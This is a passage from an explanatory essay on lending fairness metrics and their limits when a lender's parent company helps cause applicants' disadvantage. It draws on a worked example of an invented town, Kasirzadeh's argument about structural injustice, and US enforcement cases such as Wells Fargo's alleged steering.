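# Fairness metrics in lending algorithms when the lender helps cause the injustice

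## How loan algorithms are tested for fairness

Fairness metrics are statistics that compare how a decision rule treats different groups of people. Lenders have long used them to comply with US law, which has forbidden discrimination in credit for about fifty years. For most of that time, lenders have relied on statistical formulas to decide who gets a loan. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) describe lenders' compliance programs as probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice.

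These metrics cover only loan decisions. A lender may also be a landlord or an employer, or belong to a company that is. Such a lender can pass a fairness test on its loans while making the same applicants poorer through high rents or low wages. How much a pass matters in that case depends on what the test measures.

### From application to decision

An underwriting model is a formula that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. The lender fits it to past loans, using facts from each borrower's application and credit file (income, debts, missed payments, the size of the loan) and a record of whether the borrower repaid. The fitting procedure searches for the combination of facts that best separates the borrowers who repaid from those who did not. For a new applicant, the formula produces a number such as 0.72, which means that about 72 in 100 such applicants would repay.

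The lender turns that number into a decision by picking a threshold and approving everyone who scores above it. With a higher threshold, the lender avoids some defaults but also rejects some applicants who would have repaid. No threshold avoids both mistakes, because the scores predict repayment only roughly. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) built a stand-in for the model of a large US online lender, using every variable the lender used. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, their model ranked the defaulter as riskier about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

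In *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, García and Garriga (2026) studied more than 30 million US applications for home purchase loans from 2018 to 2024. Denial rates jump by 15 to 17 percentage points at the threshold where an applicant's debt payments reach half of income, although applicants at 49% and 51% pose nearly the same risk.

### Three metrics in one town

In an invented town, 1,000 homeowners and 1,000 renters apply to the same lender, whose parent company has raised rents there. (Audits usually compare races or sexes, but the arithmetic works for any two groups.) If everyone got a loan, 800 of the homeowners and 500 of the renters would repay, so the groups' repayment rates are 80% and 50%. The lender's model is equally accurate for both groups, approving 80% of the people in each group who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

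| | Homeowners | Renters |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Approved, would repay | 640 | 400 |
| Approved, would not repay | 40 | 100 |
| All approved | 680 | 500 |
| Approval rate | 68% | 50% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 80% | 80% |
| Share of approved who repay | 94% | 80% |

The last three rows correspond to the three metrics that matter most in lending. In the formulas below, P(A | B) means the share of people in B who are also in A.

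Demographic parity means equal approval rates in each group:

P(approved | renter) = P(approved | homeowner)

The town's lender fails demographic parity because it approves 50% of renters and 68% of homeowners. Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, give the best reason to want parity. If two groups differ in income or credit history because of an injustice, equal approval rates keep the lender from carrying that injustice over into credit. But they require that the extra loans not hurt the group they are meant to help, which is hard to achieve in lending. To reach 68%, the lender would have to approve 180 of the 500 renters it now refuses, and only 100 of those 500 would repay. If it chose them at random, on average 36 of the 180 would repay and 144 would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in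 Supervised Learning*, add that demographic parity rules out even a perfect model. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would still fail the test, because it would approve 80% of homeowners and 50% of renters.

Hardt and his co-authors proposed equality of opportunity as the replacement. It compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay:

P(approved | would repay, renter) = P(approved | would repay, homeowner)

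The lender passes here because it approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group. The metric assumes that repaying is the only thing a lender can fairly demand, so a person who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whether or not they rent. It also puts some of the cost of bad prediction on the lender. If the model were poor at spotting reliable renters, the lender could restore equality by finding better data, or by approving more renters overall and absorbing the defaults. It could also reject more reliable homeowners until the two rates matched, but that would lose it good customers and help no renter. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) argue that accepting equality of opportunity as sufficient means believing that a loan is worth the same to everybody who gets one, and that what happens to people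 who default doesn't matter for fairness. Both beliefs are open to dispute, and the second is especially doubtful in a town where 100 renters are about to default.

Predictive parity means that an equal share of approved applicants repay in each group:

P(would repay | approved, renter) = P(would repay | approved, homeowner)

The lender also fails this metric, at 80% against 94%. The case for the metric goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who wanted a way to detect lenders that hold one group to a higher standard. Hertweck and Heitz give the example of a bank that lends to men with a 30% chance of repaying but only to women with a chance above 70%. The women it approves will repay far more often than the men, and this difference reveals the higher standard for women.

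The average repayment rate among approved borrowers does not reveal the threshold a lender used to approve them. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Suppose the model used by the town's lender can sort each group only into a stronger and a weaker pile. Among homeowners, 94% of the stronger pile and 50% of the weaker pile would repay; among renters, the figures are 80% and 20%. Any single threshold between 50% and 80%, applied to everyone, approves both stronger piles and refuses both weaker ones, which matches the table. Approved renters then repay less often than approved homeowners. By Becker's reasoning, this would mean the lender is going easy on renters, even though it holds both groups to the same threshold.

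Each metric has a supporting argument about how to divide loans among current applicants, taking their incomes, rents and debts as given. A metric that can be defended in this way is locally justified, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that it may still have negligible social significance.

### Why the lender cannot satisfy all three

The conflict between the metrics follows from one identity, which Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, use to compare them. For any group,

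share of approved who repay × approval rate = approval rate among those who would repay × repayment rate

Both sides of the equation give the fraction of the group that gets a loan and repays it. For homeowners, the two sides are 0.94 × 0.68 and 0.80 × 0.80, which both come to 64%. For renters, both sides are 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%.

If the lender equalizes both the approval rate (demographic parity) and the approval rate among applicants who would repay (equality of opportunity), two of the four terms are the same for both groups. The groups' repayment rates are still in the ratio 8 to 5, so the shares of approved applicants who repay must also be in that ratio, and predictive parity fails. All three criteria can hold together only if the groups have equal repayment rates or the lender approves nobody who would repay.

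The lender could satisfy both equality of opportunity and predictive parity if it cut its bad loans to renters from 100 to 25. It would then approve 425 renters, of whom 400, or 94%, would repay. This would require a model that approves would-be defaulters a quarter as often among renters as among homeowners. The gap in approval rates would also widen, with 42.5% of renters approved against 68% of homeowners. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the general point for scores that predict reoffending. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that satisfies predictive parity must have at least one error rate that differs between them.

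To satisfy both demographic parity and equality of opportunity, the lender would have to approve 280 renters who will default alongside the 400 who will repay, so only 59% of approved renters would repay. Demographic parity and predictive parity would both hold if the lender chose 500 homeowners by lottery instead of using its model. Of those 500, 400 would repay, so both groups would have a 50% approval rate and an 80% repayment rate among approved applicants. But half of the reliable homeowners would go without a loan.

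A more accurate model would not resolve the conflict between fairness metrics. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other would repay their loans, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy equality of opportunity and predictive parity but still approve the two groups at those unequal rates. Hertweck and Heitz say the choice between metrics needs a moral justification rather than a technical one.

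### What audits of real lenders find

The American mortgage market resembles the invented town. In 2024, lenders turned down 27.4% of Black applicants, 20.1% of Latino applicants and 14.0% of white applicants, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race Ethnicity Sex and National Origin* (2025). The property company Zillow found that lenders denied Black applicants more often than white applicants in each of the 50 largest metropolitan areas. In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) matched federal application records to the payment histories of 39 million loans made from 2004 to 2021. Within two years, 8.3% of Black borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind, compared with 5.5% of Hispanic and 2.3% of white borrowers. The market therefore fails both demographic parity and predictive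 parity.

Equality of opportunity is harder to check, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Elzayn and colleagues partly addressed this problem by studying people who had sent nearly identical applications to several lenders and received a loan from one of them. Among those who went on to repay, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had every application approved. The estimate leaves out people who applied only once or whom every lender refused.

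The same data also point the other way. Among those of these people who had received one approval and one denial, and so were right at the approval threshold, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, as if lenders had held Black borrowers to a slightly lower standard. A likely explanation is that default models leave out something that matters, since even a detailed model fitted without race underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default.

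An unexplained gap in denial rates between applicants with similar recorded traits is a reason to examine lenders more closely, but it does not measure discrimination. After accounting for the lender and applicants' finances, García and Garriga found that Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied than white applicants, and the traits they could observe explained at most 41% of the gap. They used public records, which lack credit scores. Elzayn and colleagues used confidential files that include those scores, and the unexplained gap varied more than sixfold depending on which traits they compared and how.

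Lenders' own tests are cruder. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators, and found that every regulated lender had a testing procedure, but the procedures varied widely. One lawyer complained of "no concrete, crispy, guidance" from regulators on which metric to use. A common choice is the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by another's, which amounts to demographic parity with some tolerance for differences. Andrew Green, a data scientist formerly at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reports in *Algorithmic Fairness in Lending* that many lenders treat a ratio below 80% or 90% as a warning. The town's lender has a ratio of 50 ÷ 68, or 74%, which is below both thresholds. The national mortgage figures for 2024 give Black applicants a ratio of about 84%, which is below only the 90% threshold. After a warning, lenders typically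 look for a model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Most of those interviewed did this by removing one variable at a time and refitting the model. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those within 1 or 2% of the best performance.

Coots and colleagues object that a low ratio may reflect only a difference in creditworthiness, so they audit profit instead. They reason, also following Becker, that a lender who prices risk correctly charges risky borrowers just enough extra to cover their defaults, so loans to every group should earn about the same return. A group whose loans earn more is paying too much for its risk. They studied 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 and measured the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate the lender in effect earned after accounting for late and missing payments. Loans to Black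 borrowers returned 7.7%, and loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. On this measure, Black borrowers and men had received a discount, while women had paid a premium.

The researchers found that the lender's profit targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so the gap did not come from aiming for lower returns from them. The gap also remained in a simulation where everyone accepted the first offer, so shrewder shopping does not explain it. Their stand-in model did underestimate the risk of Black borrowers and overestimate that of women, which fits the mortgage evidence. The measure applies only to the price of loans the lender made, so a lender could refuse good Black applicants at random, charge the rest a fair price, and still pass. The finding is therefore compatible with the 6-point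 gap among mortgage applicants who went on to repay.

A lender in the invented town would also pass the profit test if it priced its loans correctly. Suppose the loans run for one year, the lender recovers nothing after a default, and it wants to earn 5% on each group. It must charge homeowners about 12% and renters about 31%. The lender passes because it earns the same return on both groups, but the renters who repay are covering the defaults of those who cannot.

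### Circumstances as given

One lender in the interviews by Black and colleagues compares its model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and rates the model low-risk if it does not worsen past disparities. Green describes the underlying dispute as whether credit models should "simply reflect the world as it is". Supporters of that approach argue that correcting society's inequities is not a lender's job, which is a reasonable position for a lender that had no part in them.

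The metrics cannot show whether the lender helped cause the renters' missed payments. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they use only three facts about each applicant: the group, the decision and the outcome. They proved that different causal histories can produce identical statistics, so no test of this type can tell them apart. A second town could have the same table, row for row, even if its renters fell behind because a flood closed the main employer and the lender's parent company never changed the rents. Demographic parity, equality of opportunity and predictive parity would come out the same in both towns. The profit measure also uses interest rates and payments, but not the reason the payments stopped. All of these measures start from the renters' 50% repayment rate, regardless of who or what caused it.

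## Why passing a fairness test may settle little when the lender caused the disadvantage

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, built her argument around a company much like the one that raised the town's rents.

### Mandy's loan

Mandy is a low-paid employee and single mother of two in a fast-growing city. A technology company, which Kasirzadeh calls the Tech Giant, wants to automate services in the city's institutions, and its presence drives up housing costs. Its well-paid employees race to buy property, while workers who can no longer afford rent sleep under road bypasses or in parks. Mandy's landlord gives her an eviction notice to renovate and charge more. Other landlords are doing the same, so she cannot find an affordable home. She applies for a bank loan, and because of the Tech Giant's involvement, an algorithm now decides who gets one.

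The company comes under public pressure to do something about housing and offers residents low-interest loans. A panel of in-house ethicists proposes that the algorithm satisfy equality of opportunity. Mandy receives the maximum amount, and the company announces in a press release that it has "operationalized social justice in automated decision making".

Kasirzadeh expects the loan to leave Mandy worse off. It will help her for a while, but given her pay and the city's rents, she will probably build up debt rather than pay it off quickly. Meanwhile, the company continues to do what made her poor.

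### The argument in steps

The argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A fairness metric assesses how an algorithm divides loans, or mistakes, among the people who apply, taking their circumstances as given.
2. The main injustice Mandy suffers is the change in her living conditions, and the Tech Giant's activities are the key cause of it.
3. The algorithm can satisfy the metric while those activities continue unchanged.
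4. A fair division of loans has social significance only if it addresses the source of the injustice as well as its effects.
5. Therefore, as long as the activities continue, the fairness of the loan algorithm has negligible social significance.

Premise 1 rests on Kasirzadeh's reading of the field. She argues that most metrics are mathematical versions of some principle of distributive justice, that is, a principle about how to share out benefits and burdens. Kasirzadeh makes Premise 2 true in her story, but it would need evidence for a real company. Premise 3 is hard to deny, since rents are not part of the definition of equality of opportunity.

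Premise 4 is the most open to dispute. Kasirzadeh supports it by pointing out that institutions and power relations shape how an algorithm's decisions affect people. She also draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that some harms come from social processes, and that changing who gets what may not resolve them while those processes continue. For example, a tenant who borrows to cover one rent increase will need another loan for the next.

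Kasirzadeh's conclusions vary in strength. The mildest, which follows from premises 1 to 3, is that the metric is incomplete because it leaves out something needed to assess the company. A stronger conclusion is that the significance of a pass depends on where the disadvantage came from, so the same figures should reassure us less about a lender that impoverished its applicants than about one that did not. This requires only a weak form of premise 4, that the source of the injustice is one of the things that matter. The strongest conclusion, that the fairness of the loans is "largely beside the point", requires premise 4 in full.

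She does not keep to the strongest version throughout the paper. Elsewhere she writes that algorithmic fairness research should take distribution seriously, and describes distributive and structural justice as complements. She also asks that assessments of algorithmic fairness include "the dynamic and compounding causal elements of injustice", meaning causes that unfold over time and build on each other. If the fairness of the algorithm hardly mattered, there would be little reason to improve these assessments.

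### The town without the rent rises

Suppose 700 of the town's 1,000 renters would repay, instead of 500, if the parent company had left rents alone. A real assessor would have to estimate this figure. The homeowners' figures and the model's error rates stay the same.

| | Homeowners | Renters, rents raised | Renters, rents left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 500 | 700 |
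| Approved, would repay | 640 | 400 | 560 |
| Approved, would not repay | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| All approved | 680 | 500 | 620 |
| Approval rate | 68% | 50% | 62% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of approved who repay | 94% | 80% | 90% |

The rent increases reduce the number of approved renters from 620 to 500. The number who borrow and repay falls from 560 to 400, and the number who borrow and default rises from 60 to 100. Yet both versions of the town satisfy equality of opportunity, with a rate of 80% for each group.

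This metric counts only applicants who would repay, and the rent rises reduced that group by 200 people. Once a renter can no longer afford the repayments, the metric doesn't count refusing them as a mistake. If the rent rises had left only ten renters able to repay and the lender had approved eight of them, the figure would still be 80%.

Demographic parity and predictive parity do change. With the rent rises, the gap in approval rates grows from 6 to 18 percentage points, and the gap in the share of approved applicants who repay grows from 4 to 14. The adverse impact ratio falls from 91%, which is above both of the usual warning levels, to 74%. A regulator who tracked the ratio over several years might notice the drop and ask about it, but the ratio alone would not show that the lender had contributed, since a flood could have lowered it just as far. The lender's usual response would be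 to look for a different model, which would not lower the rents.

Another limitation of comparing groups is that the parent company could get a perfect score by doing more damage. Suppose it also made the homeowners poorer, until only 500 of them would repay. In each group, the lender would then approve 500 people, of whom 400 would repay, and all three metrics would be equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, which depend on how other people are treated, from non-comparative ones, which do not. A renter whose landlord has made her poorer has a non-comparative complaint, which stands even if her homeowning neighbor is doing equally badly.

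The 500 renters who would still repay have also lost money to the higher rents. They may have given up savings or gone without things to stay solvent. The table does not include their loss.

### What a pass is still worth

Suppose the lender in the town with raised rents had failed the test by approving only half of the reliable renters, or 250 people instead of 400. Then 150 more renters who could have repaid would go without a loan, almost as many as the 160 good loans that the rent rises prevented. Whether the lender passed would matter a great deal to those 150 people, whatever the parent company had done. This is a serious problem for the claim that the fairness of the loans is irrelevant.

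Premise 4 also proves too much. An emergency ward treats the effects of road accidents without making the roads safer, but it still matters whether the ward treats patients fairly. If the hospital's owner also ran a dangerous road, fair treatment would matter to patients just as much, but the owner could not use it to answer complaints about the road.

This is a reason to accept the middle conclusion, that how much a pass settles depends on what caused the disadvantage. Two lenders could have identical figures, one in the town where a flood closed the main employer and one whose parent company raised the rents. In both towns, a pass shows that reliable renters and reliable homeowners had the same chance of a loan. In the flooded town, that answers much of a renter's possible complaints against the lender. In the other town, 200 people can complain that the lender's own parent company left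 them unable to repay, and the pass doesn't address that complaint. It therefore settles less there, especially if the company advertises it as proof of its commitment to justice.

The details of Mandy's case are less convincing than the general point. Kasirzadeh gives no evidence that the loan would lead to a spiral of debt, and she does not say what Mandy spends it on. Mandy might use a low-interest loan to pay for a deposit and a move to a cheaper town, or to replace a more expensive debt. She might also spend it on six months' rent and be left with nothing but the repayments. If the loan helps her, it has some significance. The objection that it would ruin her would apply equally if the lender had never affected anyone's rent.

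The story also overstates the metric's effect by saying that Mandy gets the maximum loan "thanks to" it. A metric that compares groups doesn't guarantee anything to an individual. The town's lender passes equality of opportunity and still refuses 100 of the 500 renters who would repay. And because the metric concerns only approval, it is no reason to offer anyone the maximum amount.

The prediction that Mandy will sink into debt makes this harder to explain. If she is going to default, equality of opportunity does not cover her, so the metric gives the lender no reason to approve her. Perhaps the company met its target by approving more renters overall, including Mandy. Her default would then be one that the lender accepted in order to treat others equally, and her case would illustrate the objection by Baumann and colleagues that equality of opportunity ignores what happens to people who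 default.

### One company or many causes

According to Young's definition, which Kasirzadeh quotes, structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups of people under systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. The same processes let other people dominate, or give them a wide range of opportunities. Young thought such injustice results from many people and institutions pursuing their own goals, "for the most part within the limits of accepted rules and norms". She contrasted it with wrongs that come from one person's actions or from the specific policies of a state or another powerful institution.

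Mandy's city fits this description only in part. Kasirzadeh describes the injustice there as the sum of many arguably blameless actions, and she lists the mayor and the city council among the contributors. But she also calls the Tech Giant's effect on living conditions the "key cause". If one company did most of the damage and could have acted otherwise, much of the wrong is the ordinary kind that Young distinguished from structural injustice. If the company was just one of many contributors, it could not remove the source of the injustice by itself, and it seems harsh to dismiss its loan algorithm for failing to do so.

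A company can also do identifiable damage within a process that many others sustain. In the invented town, the parent company raised the rents. But the increases hurt as much as they did because the renters had nowhere cheaper to go, which other landlords and the council's planning rules may have caused.

The argument about metrics does not depend on Young's concept of structural injustice and may be stronger without it. A company can stop raising rents, but it cannot reform a housing market alone. The case for looking beyond the metric is therefore clearest when a single company did much of the damage, and the concept fits those cases worst. Young also explained who is responsible when the causes are shared, but her account concerns what people should do about an injustice and does not help interpret a metric.

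Kasirzadeh calls for a broader evaluation of algorithms and for interdisciplinary work to make the concept of structural injustice more precise, but she gives no procedure for including causes in an assessment. She does not say how far back to trace the causes, how to measure one company's share of them, or what finding would count against the algorithm. Without some limit, every lender in an unequal society would fail the assessment, including a credit union that, unlike the Tech Giant, had never raised anyone's rent.

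### Keeping the metric but claiming less for it

One response is to keep the metrics and be more modest about what they measure. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi note in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) that theories of justice usually specify what each individual should get, and that no real system delivers this perfectly. They argue that group metrics measure whether the shortfalls hit one group harder than another. In one of their examples, a bank clerk decides every application by tossing a coin. Many loans go to the wrong people, but group membership has no influence on who gets one, so a comparison of group averages shows no problem.

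In the town, the ideal might be that everyone who would repay gets a loan. The lender falls short of it for 100 of the 500 reliable renters and 160 of the 800 reliable homeowners, a fifth of each group. On this reading, a pass means only that the two shares are equal. Hertweck and colleagues strongly agree with Kasirzadeh's argument and urge practitioners not to treat a satisfied criterion as proof of justice. They too use the phrase "structural injustice", but for shortfalls that are unfairly spread between groups, which they say is not identical to Young's meaning.

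In their account, what counts as a shortfall depends on the ideal, which suggests a way to bring the rents into the metric. Suppose the ideal is a loan for everyone who would have repaid if the parent company had not raised rents. Then 700 renters qualify. The lender approves 400 of the 500 who would repay anyway. If it approves the other 200 at its usual rate for people who would default, 40 of them get a loan. That makes 440 out of 700, or 63%, compared with 80% of homeowners. The lender fails by 17 percentage points, and the rent rises account for the entire gap.

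Closing that gap with loans would be a mistake, because bringing renters up to 80% would mean approving another 120 people who cannot afford the repayments at present rents. The adjusted figure is better used as a sign of how much damage the rents did. Hertweck and colleagues do not take this step, since they confine their analysis to what a decision system's data can show, which does not include what would have happened at lower rents.

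### When background injustice raises the stakes

Kasirzadeh's argument implies that a fair algorithm matters less when its surroundings are more unjust, but Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, give a reason to think that an unfair algorithm matters more in those conditions. They place themselves between "maximalists", who want to build a just society rather than fair algorithms, and "minimalists", who want engineers to focus only on model performance. In their view, a model that predicts worse for a systematically disadvantaged group can deserve moral criticism for that, regardless of what effects its predictions later have.

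Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) set out the principle behind this view in *Evidence Without Injustice*. A model is unjust if its developers could improve it for a disadvantaged group without making it disproportionately worse for an advantaged one. The same gap in errors is more troubling when the disadvantaged group suffers greater injustice in society, and more troubling still if that injustice caused the gap.

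The two positions are compatible. The worse off the renters are, the more serious it is to refuse those who could repay, and the weaker a pass is as evidence that the company has treated them well. Lazar and Stone's principle also requires more than equal rates. The town's lender approves 80% of reliable applicants in both groups, but it could still violate the principle if better data, such as rent payment records, would let it identify more of the reliable renters with little harm to homeowners.

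Loi and colleagues propose a further test, which comes closer to the cause of the disadvantage. They ask whether evidence would still predict the outcome in a similar world without the injustice. Their main example compares using past crime records and using camera footage of an offense to decide where to send police patrols. The records predict future crime partly because segregation and disinvestment concentrated crime in certain neighborhoods, whereas the footage would be good evidence in any society. They recommend more caution in using evidence punitively when it fails the test.

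In the town, the fact that an applicant rents would partly fail the test. At present rents, renters are 30 percentage points less likely to repay than homeowners. Without the rent rises the gap would be 10 points, so two-thirds of it is due to the lender's parent company. It is less clear what caution would require, because refusing a loan denies the applicant an opportunity but also spares some renters a debt they cannot pay. The result also depends only on whether an injustice lies behind the evidence, so it would be the same for a lender that had no part in the injustice.

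### Changing how the lender decides

Another approach criticizes how the lender reaches its decisions. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, begin with the principle that a just procedure treats like cases alike, and they ask which cases are alike. They describe a mortgage company whose highly accurate model treats several equally risky applicants as equivalent. One is a single mother whose career has gaps because she had no affordable childcare. Two others are a couple living in a district with underfunded schools, where lenders once refused to lend to Black residents. A fourth has suffered no comparable disadvantage.

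In statistical terms, the injustice is an unobserved confounder, a factor missing from the data that affects both the information on the application and the chance of repayment. In the invented town, a rent rise leaves the renter less able to repay a loan and might also lead to a missed card payment, which the model uses as an input. The model can keep predicting accurately as long as rents stay high, so its accuracy doesn't show that the situation is acceptable.

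Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want people to examine an algorithm's output before acting on it, though they do not think that all mathematical approaches to fairness must fail. Someone deciding on a loan should ask what options exist besides approval and refusal, such as different loan terms or a referral to social services, and whether a refusal would hurt one applicant more than another. If the lender is reasonably certain that injustice has put one applicant at a disadvantage compared with another, it should offer that applicant a more lenient rate. If it is unsure to what extent injustice has disadvantaged the applicant, it should give them the benefit of the doubt while it gathers more information.

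This advice is more practical than anything in Kasirzadeh's paper. A lower interest rate could even prevent some defaults by making the payments smaller. However, the advice would apply equally to a lender that had done the renters no harm. For the lender in the town, the most useful part is the question about other options, because its parent company can lower the rent, which most lenders can't do.

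### Judging by effects or by the whole system

Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, would judge an algorithm by its social impact rather than by parity between groups. They define an algorithm as racially discriminatory when using it hurts people in marginalized groups and so deepens the existing racial hierarchy. Equal error rates do not rule this out, because the same mistake can do more damage to people who are already worse off. They therefore accept that different groups may need different thresholds. For example, they endorse the legal scholar Aziz Huq's proposal that Black suspects face a higher risk threshold than white suspects because wrongful detention does more harm in Black communities.

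Kassam and Marino limit their proposal to race in the United States, but one can ask the same question about renters and homeowners. Their test takes into account what happens to the 100 renters who borrow and default. A lower threshold for renters would not automatically be an improvement, since it could add to those defaults. But the test covers only the effects of using the algorithm, which do not include the rent rises. If the loans slightly narrowed the gap between renters and homeowners while the rent rises greatly widened it, the algorithm would pass.

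Narayanan (2025) argues more broadly in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness belongs to a whole decision-making system, including the organization that runs it, the people it decides about and the society around them. Looking for fairness in an algorithm's statistics is, on this view, a category error. Narayanan would use metrics as diagnostics that might alert us to discrimination in the overall system, but never as constraints to satisfy.

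Narayanan's main example is software that screens job applicants through automated video interviews and games. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, although there is no good evidence that the products can predict who will do a job well. Employers use them mostly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centers, and seldom to hire the kind of people who build them. The harm therefore falls mainly on people with lower incomes, but no fairness metric detects it, because each metric usually covers a single decision system. Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", since the software already distracts from a broken hiring process.

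Mandy's loan fits that phrase well. The loan covers up the housing problem, and the metric makes the loan look better. But Narayanan says it is hard to test whether such small improvements hold back deeper reform or merely fail to help. Kasirzadeh's story doesn't settle the question either, because nobody in it finds out whether the company would have done more about housing if it had not been able to offer fair loans.

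Narayanan also argues that democratic politics, not scholarship, should settle how much inequality a company must correct. The example is Amazon's free same-day delivery in 2016, when White people were more than twice as likely as Black people to live in the neighborhoods Amazon chose. Amazon had not created residential segregation, so asking it to compensate for that raises a political question about redistribution. Holding a landlord responsible for its own rent increases is different, and people who oppose redistribution could still support it.

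*Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, 2026) pairs Narayanan's chapter with one by the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell. Shea (2026), in a review of the book, reports that Mitchell rejects any "Platonic" definition of fairness and argues that fairness exists only in a context and with respect to something. She and Narayanan both deny that a formula could settle what is fair, so they disagree less than the pairing suggests. But Mitchell's position allows a limited claim, such as that the town's lender is fair to reliable applicants at present rents. Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, go further than either, arguing that repair and redress should replace fairness as the foundation of algorithmic ethics.

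Studying the whole system would bring the parent company's rents into the assessment, along with the town's schools, labor market and planning rules, which also affect who can repay a loan. An assessor who wants to hold the lender to account has to separate what the company did from everything else that made the renters poor.

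## Listing the ways a lender's own conduct can harm its applicants

The assessor first lists the firm's wider conduct, meaning everything the lender or its parent company does that affects applicants, apart from approving or refusing loans.

A lender's own conduct can lower an applicant's chance of repaying in four ways. The loan's terms may make the payments too high. The lender may steer people toward a worse loan than they qualify for, or target one group with a loan that is likely to fail. Another business of the same firm may set the borrower's income or costs, as the parent company does with rents in the invented town. Finally, something the firm did years ago may still be adding to an applicant's debts or hurting their credit record.

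Cases that US agencies brought against a bank, a land developer, a college chain and a ride-hailing company illustrate these channels. None went to trial, so most of the facts are allegations that no court has tested. The bank and the ride-hailing company settled, the college chain stopped defending itself, and the developer's case was dismissed after a settlement that the judge criticized.

### The terms of the loan

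Whether someone would repay a loan depends partly on what it costs. The town's lender charges renters about 31% to earn its 5%, so a renter who borrows $1,000 for a year owes about $1,310. Some of the 100 renters who default at that price might have repaid a smaller sum.

Suppose 40 of the 100 approved renters who default at 31% would repay at 19%. Then 440 of the 500 approved renters would repay at the lower rate, up from 400. The lender would earn about 5% at either rate, because 0.88 × 1.19 and 0.80 × 1.31 both come to about 1.05, but the higher rate would cause 40 more defaults.

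The approval rate is 50% in both cases. The profit test that Coots and colleagues used cannot distinguish the two prices either, because they produce the same return. Equality of opportunity has a different weakness. When the price goes up, it excludes renters who could pay 19% but not 31%, just as it excludes them when the rent goes up.

Fees and penalties can do the same damage. A late fee adds to the debt of someone who is already short of money, and a penalty for early repayment makes it expensive to switch to a cheaper loan. An adjustable rate may start at a level the borrower can afford and then rise beyond it. The assessor should record the full schedule of charges, including those that apply only after a missed payment.

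### Steering people into worse loans

In 2012 the US Justice Department accused Wells Fargo, then the country's largest originator of home mortgages, of steering about 4,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers into subprime loans, which are designed for people with weak credit, while white borrowers with similar credit received cheaper prime loans. The department also alleged that the bank charged about 30,000 Black and Hispanic people who borrowed through mortgage brokers higher fees and rates than white borrowers for reasons unrelated to risk. According to the department, all 30,000 qualified for a loan under the bank's own criteria.

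According to the department, the harm began with the discretion the bank gave its brokers and employees. They could put an applicant in a subprime loan even when she qualified for a prime one, and they could depart from the price the bank had set based on her credit. Subprime loans often had a low introductory rate that rose sharply after two or three years, and a penalty for paying early. When the rate rose, many borrowers could no longer afford the payments, which put them at much higher risk of default or foreclosure. Someone who could have repaid a prime loan might lose her house because she was given a subprime one.

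A test of approval rates would have counted all of these borrowers as approvals. A bank could reach perfect parity on that test by approving both groups at the same rate and giving one of them worse loans. Predictive parity might have detected the extra defaults, but by Becker's reasoning they would look like leniency toward Black and Hispanic borrowers. Even the profit test could miss the problem, because overcharging raises a loan's return while the resulting defaults lower it.

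The investigators looked at which loan each person got and what it cost. Thomas Perez, then head of the department's Civil Rights Division, said they had reviewed internal documents and data on more than 2.7 million loans.

Wells Fargo settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the magazine BLAC. A court entered the settlement in September 2012, with $125 million in compensation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. Wells Fargo Bank*. The Justice Department now puts compensation at $184.3 million, plus $50 million in down payment assistance.

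### Targeting a group with a loan that is likely to fail

Steering affects which loan an applicant gets, while targeting affects who applies. Colony Ridge sold vacant lots near Houston, Texas, and financed the purchases. The Justice Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued the company in December 2023. Their complaint, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Colony Ridge Development, LLC* (2023), alleged that it advertised almost entirely in Spanish, promised that everyone qualified, and did not check whether buyers could repay. About 91% of its transactions over five years involved a Hispanic buyer, in a metropolitan area that is about 38% Hispanic.

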